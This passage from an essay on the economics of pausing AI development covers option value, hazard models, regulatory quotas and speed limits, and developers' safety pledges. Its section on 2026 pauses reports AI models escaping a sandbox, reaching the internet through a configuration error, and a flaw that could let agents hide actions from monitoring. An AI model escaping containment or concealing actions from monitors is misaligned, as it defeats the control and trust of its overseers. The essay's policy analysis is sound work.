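compared with 50 for scaling now. Waiting is better, but none of the gain is quasi-option value, because no news arrives. In Traeger's terms, the research raises simple option value, which is what it is worth to be able to act later without news, from 40 to 70. The research does not have to be very effective. If it removes a share s of the danger, waiting is worth 40 + 60s, which is more than 50 if s is above one-sixth.

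If the developer also learned the truth before period two, waiting would be worth 95. Quasi-option value would then be 25 instead of 50, because a safer system leaves less bad news to discover. Even so, learning and repair can together justify a delay that neither would justify alone. If waiting exposes a dangerous system with probability q, it is worth

40 + 60s + 50q(1 − s).

When s and q are both 0.1, waiting is worth 46 with the research alone and 45 with the news alone, but 50.5 with both.

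A developer that would scale whatever it found gains nothing from learning more about the danger, but it still benefits from research that reduces it. That research is a reason to wait only if it has to come before scaling. If the developer could scale now and halve the chance of danger as easily afterwards, before any harm occurred, scaling now would be worth 10 + 95 − 25 = 80. Software companies routinely fix faults after release, but a developer cannot fix copies of model parameters that it has already published.

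### Danger while the developer waits

Now suppose that waiting brings perfect news but also an extra chance d of a disaster that costs 500 and ends the project. Waiting is worth

(1 − d) × 90 − d × 500 = 90 − 590d,

which is more than 50 only if d is below about 0.068. If the delay halves the danger but brings no news, the limit is about 0.035.

These limits apply to the whole delay rather than to each year. If the extra danger is 1.5 percent a year, the developer should be willing to wait four years for perfect news but not five.

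Only dangers that scaling now would remove count towards d. For example, criminals might misuse existing AI systems, or a pandemic might break out that a more capable system could have helped to prevent. If the danger were the same whether or not the developer scaled, scaling now would be worth 50 − 540d, and waiting would be better as long as d was below 0.8. Anyone who argues for scaling now because the present is dangerous therefore has to show that the new system would soon reduce the danger.

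### State hazard and step hazard

A more capable system may bring new dangers as well as remove old ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished dangers that build up with time from dangers that come with each advance. The economist Li Gan builds a model on this distinction in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model, state hazard accrues for every month that people operate a system of a given capability, and step hazard is added with every advance to a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows.

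Let F be capability, which rises from 0 to 1. Let h(F) be the state hazard per month, k(F) the step hazard per unit of progress, and t′(F) the number of months that each unit of progress takes. Without safety research, the total hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF,

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A developer that goes half as fast doubles the first integral and leaves the second as it was. Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month and step hazard adds up to 0.3. A developer that takes 20 months has a total hazard of 0.5, or a 39 percent chance of catastrophe. One that takes 40 months has a total of 0.7, or 50 percent.

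The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2026 work Gan draws on, use this accounting to show how speed can lower total risk. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises a related argument from an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner. A society may pass through a "time of perils", when it can build technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can shorten that period and improve the chance of long-run survival, even if it makes the next few years more dangerous.

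This argument compares different speeds towards the same destination. A society that stopped earlier would avoid the step hazard of the remaining advances, but it would face its current state hazard for as long as it stayed there. The argument also leaves out what people could do with the extra time. Suppose the developer in the last example first spent 20 months on safety research, at a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the research halved every later hazard. Its total hazard would be 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, or a 36 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly lower than if it had set out at once.

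### Hardware overhang

Chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause in training, building up unused potential called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers could use it all at once and advance explosively, which Bostrom suggests could be riskier than steady progress. The world would also have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In a more extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, when no government could control them. Gan reports a similar warning from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, about computing power left unused under an international agreement.

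An overhang can also make a pause safer. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress. Safety research achieves nothing during the pause, but computing power keeps growing, so the developer advances faster afterwards and spends less time at each dangerous level. The pause adds about 0.03 to the total hazard, because early systems are not very dangerous, and the faster progress afterwards removes 0.20. The probability of catastrophe falls by almost 5 percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability instead, because the system people keep using during the pause is already dangerous.

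This result assumes that step hazard depends on how far a developer advances, not how fast. If step hazard per month rose with the square of speed, a developer that advanced twice as fast for half as long would incur twice as much in total. Gan accepts that faster catching up could then make a pause harmful. Speed could plausibly increase the hazard of each step, because a faster developer has less time to test each system and may take several more steps before harm from an earlier one appears.

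Developers also do not have to use the overhang. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety research. But competitive pressure could push it to go faster, so keeping to the original path probably requires a speed limit that stays in force after the pause.

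A pause might also shrink the overhang, because companies buy chips largely to train and sell better models and might buy fewer if they could not train them. Gan's model omits this effect because computing power grows at the same rate under every rule.

### Bostrom's case for launching early

In a paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Bostrom argues that waiting is deadly too, because 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

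His calculations take a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without superintelligence, he assumes, they will live another 40 years on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching increases life expectancy when

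(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds if x is below 97 percent. If medicine raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

When people can postpone the launch, safety research has time to lower the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let P be the current chance that a launch would kill everyone, and r the rate at which research reduces it. Bostrom's solution implies that it is better to keep waiting as long as

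rP + m₁ > m₀(1 − P).

The term rP is the fall in risk from waiting another year. The small term m₁ represents the ordinary life people live during that year, as a fraction of the 1,400 years at stake. The right side is the loss from people who die during the year and so miss a launch that would have succeeded. They should therefore launch once P has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

The table gives the results if the initial risk is 50 percent.

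| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 3% | 44% | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, the lives lost during another year of waiting outweigh the reduction in risk. If it is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that further waiting would achieve little. The longest waits are justified at intermediate rates, when research takes years to make AI safe but reduces the risk enough each year to be worth the delay.

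The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they discount later years of life at 3 percent a year, centuries of extra life count for much less, and the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97 to about 44 percent. If life after a launch were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to about 72 percent.

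In all of these cases, waiting serves to make the system safer rather than to learn how dangerous it is, because everyone knows in advance how the risk will fall. Bostrom adds learning in a separate model, where the system's initial risk is unknown and could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by a fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

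Being able to respond to the tests raised expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 percent across eight scenarios. In one, the tests lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, good results let people end a long wait early, which shortened the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raised the risk at launch. Bostrom attributes the small gains in utility partly to his assumption that the tests would be infrequent and insensitive.

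### Why he prefers a late pause

Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers build AGI and before they deploy it widely. Researchers can study only weaker systems until AGI exists. They can then test it and use it to help with their work, but he expects progress to slow once they have solved the easier problems.

In one illustration, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 50 percent, and research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year until AGI arrives. The risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for another year, and 5 percent after that. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, exactly the period of fast progress, and ends with a launch at a risk of about 20 percent.

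If people could choose when AGI arrives, the best policy in Bostrom's model would be to build it at once and then pause for the same 1.3 years, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26 percent.

The approach depends on the developer pausing before launch. If a developer hurried to AGI and then launched without pausing, perhaps because a rival was close behind, the risk would be 50 percent, compared with 39 percent if it had taken the full five years and still not paused. A developer that doubts it will be able to pause then therefore has more reason to develop AGI slowly. Bostrom notes that leading developers are at most a few months ahead of their rivals, which leaves little room for one of them to pause alone.

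### Objections to counting only people alive today

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future generations, especially since much of Bostrom's earlier work was about why they matter. He also objects that Bostrom's paper measures how long and how well people live but mostly ignores what they want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he argues that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not mention consent.

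Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Häggström regards this disclaimer as a way to avoid responsibility for a conclusion that policymakers may take literally. Responding to similar criticism in the paper's online discussion, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view is not his overall view, but that he considers it one possible part of a more plausible view and therefore worth examining separately.

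A reader in that discussion objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. The calculation for launching now or never does imply that they should have accepted a 96 percent risk of extinction for a 4 percent chance of living 1,400 years, a gamble few people today would want them to have taken.

The person-affecting view also implies that a 50 percent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of half of humanity. If future people count, the chance of extinction is far worse, because the surviving half could have descendants.

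At the opposite extreme, suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives. Ordinary deaths then no longer provide a reason to hurry. The only cost of waiting is the yearly chance b that humanity dies out from some other cause, and it is better to keep waiting as long as

rP > b(1 − P).

Bostrom describes a similar 2021 model by Damon Binder. Suppose b is 0.1 percent a year, the initial risk from AI is 50 percent, and research reduces that risk by 10 percent a year. The optimal wait is then about 38 years in Binder's model, until the risk is below 1 percent, compared with 9.4 years in Bostrom's. If research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, the optimal wait rises to about 170 years in Binder's model but falls to zero in Bostrom's.

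Economists who include the future lost to extinction in their calculations also tend to favour caution. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction from AI that can do all economically valuable work, even if the risk were low. If nobody could reduce the risk to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop such AI at all. This result can change if the satisfaction people can get from greater wealth has no upper limit, because the possible gains could then outweigh even extinction.

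### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Gan asks what a regulator could promise if it slowed AI development to make time for safety research. A ceiling would limit the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a deadline would limit how late each level of capability could arrive, to keep a rival from taking the lead. The regulator has to write the rules before it knows how productive safety research will be.

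In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable systems, and safety research. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later hazard. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S),

so each addition of about 0.69 to S halves it.

Suppose the ceiling is c and the final system would have a state hazard of h(1) without any safety knowledge. Before that system arrives, the developer needs at least ln[h(1)/c] of safety knowledge. If the developer can add at most g a month using all its computing power, the work takes at least ln[h(1)/c]/g months, whatever order it is done in.

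Gan's numerical scenario begins with an AI system that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. Getting from the first to the second takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more. Without safety knowledge, the final system's monthly hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it nearly six times. At Gan's benchmark productivity, this research takes at least 17 months. If it were less than 57 percent as productive, it would take more than the 30 months available, and no rule could both meet the deadline and keep the hazard within the ceiling.

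Gan then describes a policy that can keep them, which he calls "learn-then-replay". The developer first puts all of its computing power into safety research for 12 months. It then follows its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its computing power for this throughout and the rest for safety.

A developer that follows learn-then-replay keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as the benchmark. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. At the benchmark, it is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent for a developer that goes at full speed.

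Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They get no services for the first two and a half years, because the developer serves nobody until the final system is ready. If the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as the benchmark, it could use a version with 7.5 months of initial research. That would reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent but leave an 8 percent risk.

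The ceiling alone would not make development safe, because if the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. Learn-then-replay is much safer because it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

These figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not on measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk at full speed, and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up. It also judged that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates that, to reduce the risk that much, each month of research at the usual level of effort would have to remove 8.3 percent of every later hazard. He uses that rate as his benchmark.

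Others put the danger much lower. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 percent. In his model, research has to be just as productive when the starting risk is lower, but only because he lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If the ceiling stayed the same, the regulator could keep its promises with less productive research.

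### Early or late

Bostrom prefers a late pause, but in Gan's main case the best time to pause is at the start. In that case, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. No later start does better, because early systems are relatively safe to live with and knowledge gained early protects people from every later system.

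Gan's answer changes if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the 18 months and half of what researchers learn at the beginning no longer applies. The best pause then starts in month 9. But it leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start, so the timing makes little difference.

Bostrom and Gan disagree partly because they expect safety research to improve by different amounts. In Bostrom's illustration, research briefly becomes more than 20 times as productive once AGI exists. He also counts the people who die of other causes while they wait, which adds to the harm of an early delay. Gan counts only catastrophes caused by AI and reports lost services separately.

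### How productive is safety research?

Gan gives a simple condition for a short pause in the case where the developer afterwards continues exactly as it would have done. Let m be the fraction of later hazard that a month of research removes, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the hazard of spending another month with the current system. The pause lowers the risk of catastrophe if

m × A > w.

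At the start of Gan's scenario, with research at its usual level, a month of delay removes about 0.12 of hazard and adds only 0.002. By month 16, the current system is so dangerous, and so little hazard lies ahead, that a delay adds more hazard than it removes. If m is zero, a delay can only add to the hazard in this calculation. A rule that limited capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and gave safety research 25 percent would extend the scenario's 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points.

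According to Gan, nobody has measured m. Amodei argued in September 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but not a number that a regulator can use. Anthropic discovered its January incident after suspending some of its tests, which shows that a pause can produce useful work, but not how much that work reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

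Researchers can measure how often a model misbehaves in tests before and after they apply a new safety method. A method that halves failures may not reduce the danger by as much, because it may prevent mostly minor failures or teach the model to behave well only when it recognises a test. Researchers would also need to check whether the method still works on a larger model. In a version of Gan's scenario where half of the knowledge loses its value as systems become more capable, learn-then-replay requires research to be more productive than in the benchmark.

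A developer may need only a rough estimate of how much danger research would remove. In the training-run example, if waiting brings no news and no extra danger, the developer only has to know whether a period of research would remove more than one-sixth of the danger.

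## Rules for slowing or stopping, and whether developers would follow them

News gained by waiting is worth something only if the developer would act on it, which the training-run example has so far taken for granted. Suppose that waiting exposes a dangerous system with probability q, and that a developer that sees the danger gives up scaling with probability c and otherwise goes ahead. Waiting is then worth

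40 + 50qc,

so it beats scaling now only if qc is above 0.2. If a delay has an even chance of exposing the danger, c has to be above 0.4. If c is below 0.2, even perfect news does not justify waiting. With the imperfect safety test, waiting is worth 40 + 31c, and c has to be above about 0.32.

A developer may have good commercial reasons to ignore a bad test result. A system that the test has flagged has a 47 percent chance of being dangerous, so scaling it would bring society as a whole an expected net loss of 182. But a developer that collected all the gains and bore only a tenth of the harm would expect to gain about 29. It would stop only if it bore more than 22.5 percent of the harm. So c depends partly on incentives, which a regulator can change.

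### A fee and a quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, ask how a regulator should deal with a developer that is better informed than the regulator and more willing to take risks. In their model, the developer raises the level of a technology step by step and cannot lower it again. As it does so, it privately learns whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and it can stop at any point. The regulator sees the level reached, but not what the developer has learned or how much there was to learn. The regulator can only set charges that depend on that level.

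The two economists look for a robust rule, meaning one whose worst result, across all the ways the developer might learn, is at least as good as the worst result of any other rule. They find that a fixed participation fee combined with a hard quota meets this standard. Below the quota, the developer pays nothing extra for going further.

A variation on the training run shows why. Suppose a system of scale l is worth 100l if it is safe and −500l² if it is dangerous, so scale 1 gives the usual 100 and −500. This version omits the immediate benefit of 10 and assumes the developer bears a fifth of the harm.

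| Estimated chance of danger | Best scale for society | Best scale for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 9.5 |

Suppose the regulator sets a quota of 0.9, and the developer has reached 0.6 when it learns that the chance of danger is 50 percent. The developer stops voluntarily, and it is right to stop. Because it is more willing to take risks than the regulator, any news bad enough to stop it would also have stopped the regulator. A tax on each further step could instead make the developer stop when society would gain from more development.

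The quota is meant to restrain a developer that wants to continue. A developer that has learned nothing would want to continue to 4.5, where society's expected loss is about 608. One that has learned that the danger is only 5 percent would also want to continue, and society would benefit if it went as far as 1.9. The regulator can't tell them apart, since both would claim to have good news. With a hard quota, society forgoes some benefit in the second case to avoid a much larger loss in the first.

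No rule can guarantee society a better result than the fee and quota do, because the developer might learn nothing, and in that case they already give the best result available. If the developer learns something and stops early, society is at least as well off as if the developer had continued to the quota. If the developer continues to the quota whatever it learns, society's result is the same on average as it would be without the learning.

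A proportional tax without a quota has no such floor, so society's possible loss is unlimited. In the worst case that Koh and Sanguanmoo construct, the developer learns nothing for a while, and then the absence of disasters makes it just optimistic enough to keep going. They think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as biotechnology that could start a pandemic.

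The best quota depends on how much the regulator values revenue from the fee. In the main model, the regulator values this revenue and sets a fee equal to the gain the developer expects before learning anything. In the example, the best quota then rises from 0.9 to 1.5, with a fee of 112.5, because the revenue compensates for the extra risk. A regulator that cared little about revenue would keep the quota close to 0.9. That lower quota seems the better guide when the possible harm includes deaths.

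Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms may test new products within set limits without facing all the usual rules. By 2020, regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set up sandboxes for financial technology, and the European Union's AI Act requires member states to have them for AI. A regulator that is also learning should adjust the quota as its own beliefs change, without relying on the developer's reports.

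### An adaptive speed limit

In the main 2024 model, people learn only by scaling. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, so what people know depends on both the level of the technology and the date. The two can interact. For example, a side effect may appear only after a large system has run for a long time.

The regulator uses only its own information to work out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology. The level on that path at each date is the highest the developer may reach. This cap can rise over time but never falls, because nobody can reverse what the developer has already done. The developer may go more slowly, and it pays no fee because this regulator places no value on revenue.

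In the earlier example of partial scaling, a regulator that expected the imperfect safety test would cap the system at 2.6 percent of full scale in period one. The regulator would raise the cap to full scale if the system passed and keep the cap if the test flagged the system. A developer that bore a tenth of the harm would have gone to full scale at once, because it would have ignored a flag anyway.

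This speed limit is robust in a stronger sense than before, because it gives the best guarantee over every way the developer might learn and over a range of preferences, including those of developers that bear only part of the harm or take an outsized share of the gains. The developer might know no more than the regulator, and then no rule can do better than the regulator's own best path. If the developer knows more and chooses to go more slowly, it has decided that keeping the level low is worth the benefits it gives up. Society has more to lose than the developer from a dangerous technology, so on average it gains from the slower pace too.

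### Why a regulator would keep to the limit

A regulator can announce a rule and later regret it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator could not replace the rest of it with an alternative that is never worse from then on and sometimes better. This comparison ignores fees already paid.

A pause of fixed length fails this test in the training-run example. If researchers showed two months into a six-month pause that the system was safe, the regulator would have no reason to continue it. If researchers still knew nothing after six months but expected a decisive result in the seventh, the regulator would want an extension. A developer that foresaw this might ignore the announced date and lobby for a different one. Under an adaptive limit, the regulator has no reason to renegotiate because it chooses the best cap for its current information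 at each date.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that is both robust and time-consistent. Any other robust rule has to impose the same cap and let the developer reach it without a net penalty. Such a rule might charge less to developers that get closer to the cap. But once development had begun, the regulator would want to remove that discount, because it encourages the developer to continue after bad news.

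The result still holds if people can reduce the danger while they wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a dangerous technology become safe at a rate that falls as the developer scales. The regulator then accounts for this when calculating the best path.

A regulator will still want to follow a time-consistent rule later, but only if its aims stay the same. A new government that cared less about the harm, or more about national prestige, would calculate a different path.

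### Rivals and enforcement

The model has one developer, so it does not cover a rival outside the regulator's reach that could scale first.

The model also has an infinite penalty for exceeding the cap, so no developer exceeds it. Real penalties are finite, and regulators miss some violations. Suppose a developer that bears a fifth of the harm must wait for the imperfect test and obey its result. Waiting is worth 79 to this developer and scaling at once is worth 90, so it gains 11 by breaking the rule. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine must exceed 110 to deter the developer. Whether developers follow a legal limit therefore depends on whether the regulator can detect and punish violations.

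Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also write that, with hindsight, the 2023 call for a pause seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. Their paper is dated June 2026, the month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### Pledges with exceptions

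Where no law makes a developer stop, c depends on what the developer has promised and whether it keeps its promises. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as signs that leading developers want to gain time for safety work. In the 2023 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped that promise for cases where it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could become less safe. OpenAI had similarly said in 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

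The argument is sound if the rival is more careless and would go ahead, but the exception could apply often. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a developer has a significant lead a quarter of the time, and stops on bad news whenever it has that lead but never otherwise. Then c is 0.25, and a delay is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of exposing the danger.

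### Proposals to slow everyone down

A common limit would remove most of the need for such exceptions. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", and companies in several countries would scale slowly instead of racing in secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, said companies should be open about "everything but the model weights" (the trained parameters) so that outsiders could check their work. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development dismissed the idea.

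The plan deals with rivals and verification, which the speed-limit model leaves out. Taken literally, however, a target of 2040 has the weakness of any fixed date. A government would have little reason to wait until 2040 if it became confident in 2033 that superintelligence would be safe, and no reason to proceed in 2040 if it still had no solution. In August, the AI Futures Project followed the plan with tentative proposals for American regulation, which would not need China's agreement.

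Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he favours checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a defined level of capability, its developer would have to show that it had specific safety properties before going further or deploying it. This is close to an adaptive speed limit, because the limit changes with the evidence. But the regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model relies on its own information, whereas much of the evidence at a checkpoint would come from the developer.

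Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would narrow that gap. The evaluators could investigate incidents, examine how a company trains its models and publish their findings. They might also help rivals confirm that a company had stopped, which matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race. Amodei thinks governments may need to grant exemptions from competition law so that companies can agree on common limits.

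In November, Anthropic's CEO went further and announced that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's measure limits how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable it becomes, as a quota does.

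UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) points out that 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends. Suppose that in the training-run example a 90-day wait lowers the payoff by 10 and has an even chance of exposing a danger, that the loss and the learning accumulate steadily, and that the developer always acts on bad news. The full wait is worth 65. A 14-day wait lowers the payoff by only about 1.6 but has a 10 percent chance of exposing the danger, so it is worth about 53.5. That is better than scaling now, but the gain is less than a quarter of the gain from waiting 90 days. Amodei has said Anthropic may extend the 14-day period.

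### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

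The next pause came within a month. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI had suspended internal use of its frontier models, and that this use resumed the same day. During the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

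On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. It said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the delay.

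| Pause | What prompted it | What stopped | What had restarted by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | A model escaped its sandbox | Frontier training, including the largest planned run | The largest run, on August 28 |
| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Both, after 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | A higher standard for security and alignment, with no incident | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks | Nothing; the delay was due to last until January |

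### What the pauses say about c

These cases count against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI stopped twice in two months, although its rivals kept working. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after it went public, when investors had strong reason to want a new model soon. It was not responding to an incident, and by its own account no company had much of a lead. The February revision of its policy would have allowed it to continue. Amodei said that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

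The same record can support a much lower estimate of c. OpenAI acted only after its models had broken out, so it learned of the problem by running them. The September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI decided when to end it. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. Anthropic's delay was longer and came before any harm, but it covered only one stage of one model.

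Companies also choose which decisions to announce. Outsiders don't know how often a developer found something worrying and continued, so three pauses don't show that developers pause whenever they should. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, sometimes does not, and in other cases has had little choice.

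None of the three pauses tested c as the training-run example defines it, since in each case the company meant to go ahead once it had made repairs. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closer, but OpenAI had already trained that model. What the pauses do show is some willingness to stop for repairs, which can justify waiting even if c is zero. Suppose a developer that discovers a danger always tries to repair the system and then scales it whatever happens, and that the repair works with probability f. A successful repair turns a loss of 500 into a gain of 100, so waiting is worth

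40 + 60qf.

If q and f are both one-half, this is 55, and waiting is still better than scaling now. If the repair only seems to work, waiting is worth 40. When developers pause to make repairs and then carry on, the value of waiting therefore depends heavily on whether anyone independent checks the repairs before scaling resumes.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies mostly on repair. He argues that developers can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says he believes safe AI is possible, adding that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition for stopping is harder to meet than the one in the training-run example, where a developer should refuse to scale a system once the chance of danger is above one in six, even if it remains confident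 that somebody will eventually build a safe one.
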